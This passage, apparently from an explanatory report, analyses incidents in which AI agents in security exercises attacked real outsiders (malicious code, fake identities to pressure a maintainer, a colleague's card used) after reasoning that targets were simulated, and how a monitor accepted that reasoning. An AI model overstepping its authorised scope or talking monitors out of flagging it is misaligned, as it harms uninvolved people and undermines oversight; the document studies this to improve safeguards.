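| Research model | Reasoning that began by stating the target was real | Stopped in 100% |

The Mythos 5 results are hard to reconcile with the July explanation. Clearer signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model wrote, just before committing to its plan, that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. If a false belief that the target was simulated had caused the attacks, weakening that belief should have reduced them, but the attack rate barely changed. The model stopped only when the evidence left no doubt, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish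 the software in 22% of runs. In effect, it continued until it was nearly certain it would do harm, when it should have stopped at a small chance of harm.

Opus 4.7 had already accepted that the company was real, so more proof made no difference. Its behaviour rightly depended on permission, but it assumed it had permission. In re-runs without any edit, it questioned who owned the system or whether it was authorised only 1.5% of the time. When researchers asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that it had no authorisation.

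Resampling makes the research model's decision to stop look much less reassuring. In July, Anthropic had cautiously noted that only the most recent of the three models had stopped, which was consistent with more advanced models behaving better. But when researchers re-ran the model for up to ten actions from the point where it had recognised the company, it stopped only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and 94% within 500. If a model that carries on once is likely to carry on again, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

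Resampling also showed that an instruction's effect can fade quickly. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing in Mythos 5's context, the model stopped in 90% of runs. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own work followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. The reminder was still in context each time, so this is a different problem from the loss of rules in a summary.

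These experiments repeat only part of each run, so where the earlier record already contained harmful actions, some of the later misbehaviour may simply continue them. The edited records can't perfectly reproduce the original environment, and other language models graded most of the results. The comparisons between conditions are therefore more reliable than the individual percentages.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

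The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident between 25 and 28 July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran two security exercises 122 times with seven models, which it had deliberately given internet access so that they could download tools. It later found that the models had taken 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

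In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits, which may have encouraged the model to look outside them. But it also acted this way in runs where it had everything it needed.

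In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reported their own version of the resampling tests in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the summary of the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. For each edited summary, they let the model continue its task with simulated tools and separately asked it about the maintainer.

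After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with all 16 edits it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but any attack after such an instruction is alarming.

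Six of the seven models in this experiment, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. As with refusals in chat and with tools, a model's answer to a question did not reliably predict what it did during a task.

Anthropic's plain statement that a host was real stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route, but AISI's statements mostly didn't stop it. Timing may explain the difference. Anthropic's statement appeared in the latest tool output, before the model had committed to its plan. AISI's information came when the model was about to carry out the attack, in a summary of past work that also contained contrary claims.

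Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes would have also supported the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 made more of these mistakes than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

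METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, and AISI is also sharing its records with METR. METR doesn't seem to have published a review of the incidents or the records yet. Its October paper by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, is about a different document.

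### Newer models in simulated copies

Both organisations built simulated exercises to see how common the behaviour is. Anthropic used exercises that could be solved only by going out of scope, and counted runs with any severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. AISI used 100 scenarios and counted runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

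| Model | Any severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 was by far the worst in both tests. The other rates depend heavily on the test, and the figure for Mythos 5.1 is about a hundred times higher in Anthropic's than in AISI's. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions and used a program that tried to provoke bad behaviour. Newer models weren't consistently better. In Anthropic's test, the older Opus 4.7 acted harmfully in 22% of runs, less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the same problem, trying to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's runs.

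In Anthropic's simulated test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the test leaves unclear how they would act on the real internet. They might behave better there, or they might wrongly conclude that it is also a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

The results can also be too favourable. A model may hold back from harmful actions because it suspects that its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) is being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in such a test in only 2% of AISI's runs, while the later Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from better detection of tests. They recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says it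 knows the situation isn't real.

Training may have encouraged Claude to assume that it is in a simulation. Many of the tasks that Anthropic uses in reinforcement learning are simulated, so a model that makes this assumption during training is usually right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that it was in a simulation. In one case, it paid with a colleague's card because the website was only a test site. Nobody lost any money, but the same excuse would be dangerous if the model used it where the card was real. Anthropic found no definite cause for the behaviour, which became less common as training went on.

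Anthropic found that it helps to train the model on tasks that are impossible to complete legitimately and to reward it only for accepting this. Before releasing Mythos 5, it trained one version with some of these tasks and another without them. It released the version trained without them because employees found it more usable, a choice it now considers a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider set of such tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

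### Who should decide that a target is fictional

An agent with a task to finish benefits from concluding that a constraint doesn't apply, and in these incidents the same agent also judged the evidence. When a researcher asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, it answered 5%. When the researcher asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less, though it had learned nothing new about the target. If an attack on a real organisation is more than 100 times as bad as a failed exercise, which seems likely, even a 1% chance is too high to go ahead.

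Another experiment suggests that the pressure to finish matters. Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made it impossible. The model gave up in every re-run within four turns of losing its target. The instruction also implied that faults could occur, so the incentive may not be the only cause. Still, giving an agent an honest way to stop takes little effort, and the early Opus 4.6 tried to use one eight times.

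A reasonable reply is that simulations do need different rules. A test of hacking ability is useless if the model refuses to hack, and a model that stopped at every realistic detail could never finish a realistic exercise. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions that made the incidents possible. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) similarly wrote that AISI itself had accidentally attacked other organisations.

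The reply is right that keeping the ban on hacking would be needlessly strict for fictional machines. But an attack's legitimacy depends on the consent of the target's owner, and simulation matters only because simulated targets have no outside owner. An operator can therefore permit attacks only on a list of named systems, without mentioning whether they are real. In a sealed exercise this rule restricts almost nothing, because there is nothing else to attack. If the seal fails, the rule still protects outsiders. This is a small example of causal invariance, because the rule depends on what makes an attack harmful rather than on how real the surroundings look.

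Such a list takes some work because the designers have to include every imitation service that a valid solution might use, and Anthropic itself isn't sure whether publishing the software was an intended solution to the Mythos 5 exercise. Putting the list in the prompt is also not enough. AISI's 100 scenarios specified which target was in scope, and Mythos 5 still tried to attack outsiders in 60% of runs. The network itself should block connections to anything that isn't on the list, so that the limit holds even if the model ignores the prompt. AISI (2026) also concluded after its investigation that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave.

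Of the three notions of similarity, distribution-shift detection would have been the most useful in Anthropic's exercises. A sealed exercise should have no outside traffic, so a single connection to a public address is enough reason to stop the run. In its second search, Anthropic checked about 481 million records for signs of outside traffic and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed them. Outside traffic was a weaker signal for AISI because some of it was normal in its exercises, and AISI's alarm came only when data left through an anonymity network. A bisimulation metric based on harm would put a real company far from an imitation of it, but computing that distance would require already knowing which one the agent had reached.

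Some cases will still need judgement. The agent can be free to stop whenever it suspects that a target is real, since a needless stop only wastes an exercise. But the decision to lift a constraint should come from a party that gains nothing from it, such as a person outside the test or a separate monitoring model.

A separate model helps only if the agent can't persuade it. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews records afterward, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. By contrast, the research model's harm was hard to see in its actions, and the monitor noticed it only when the model wrote about it. A monitor should therefore take an agent's admission of harm seriously but give very little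 weight to its claim that everything is simulated.
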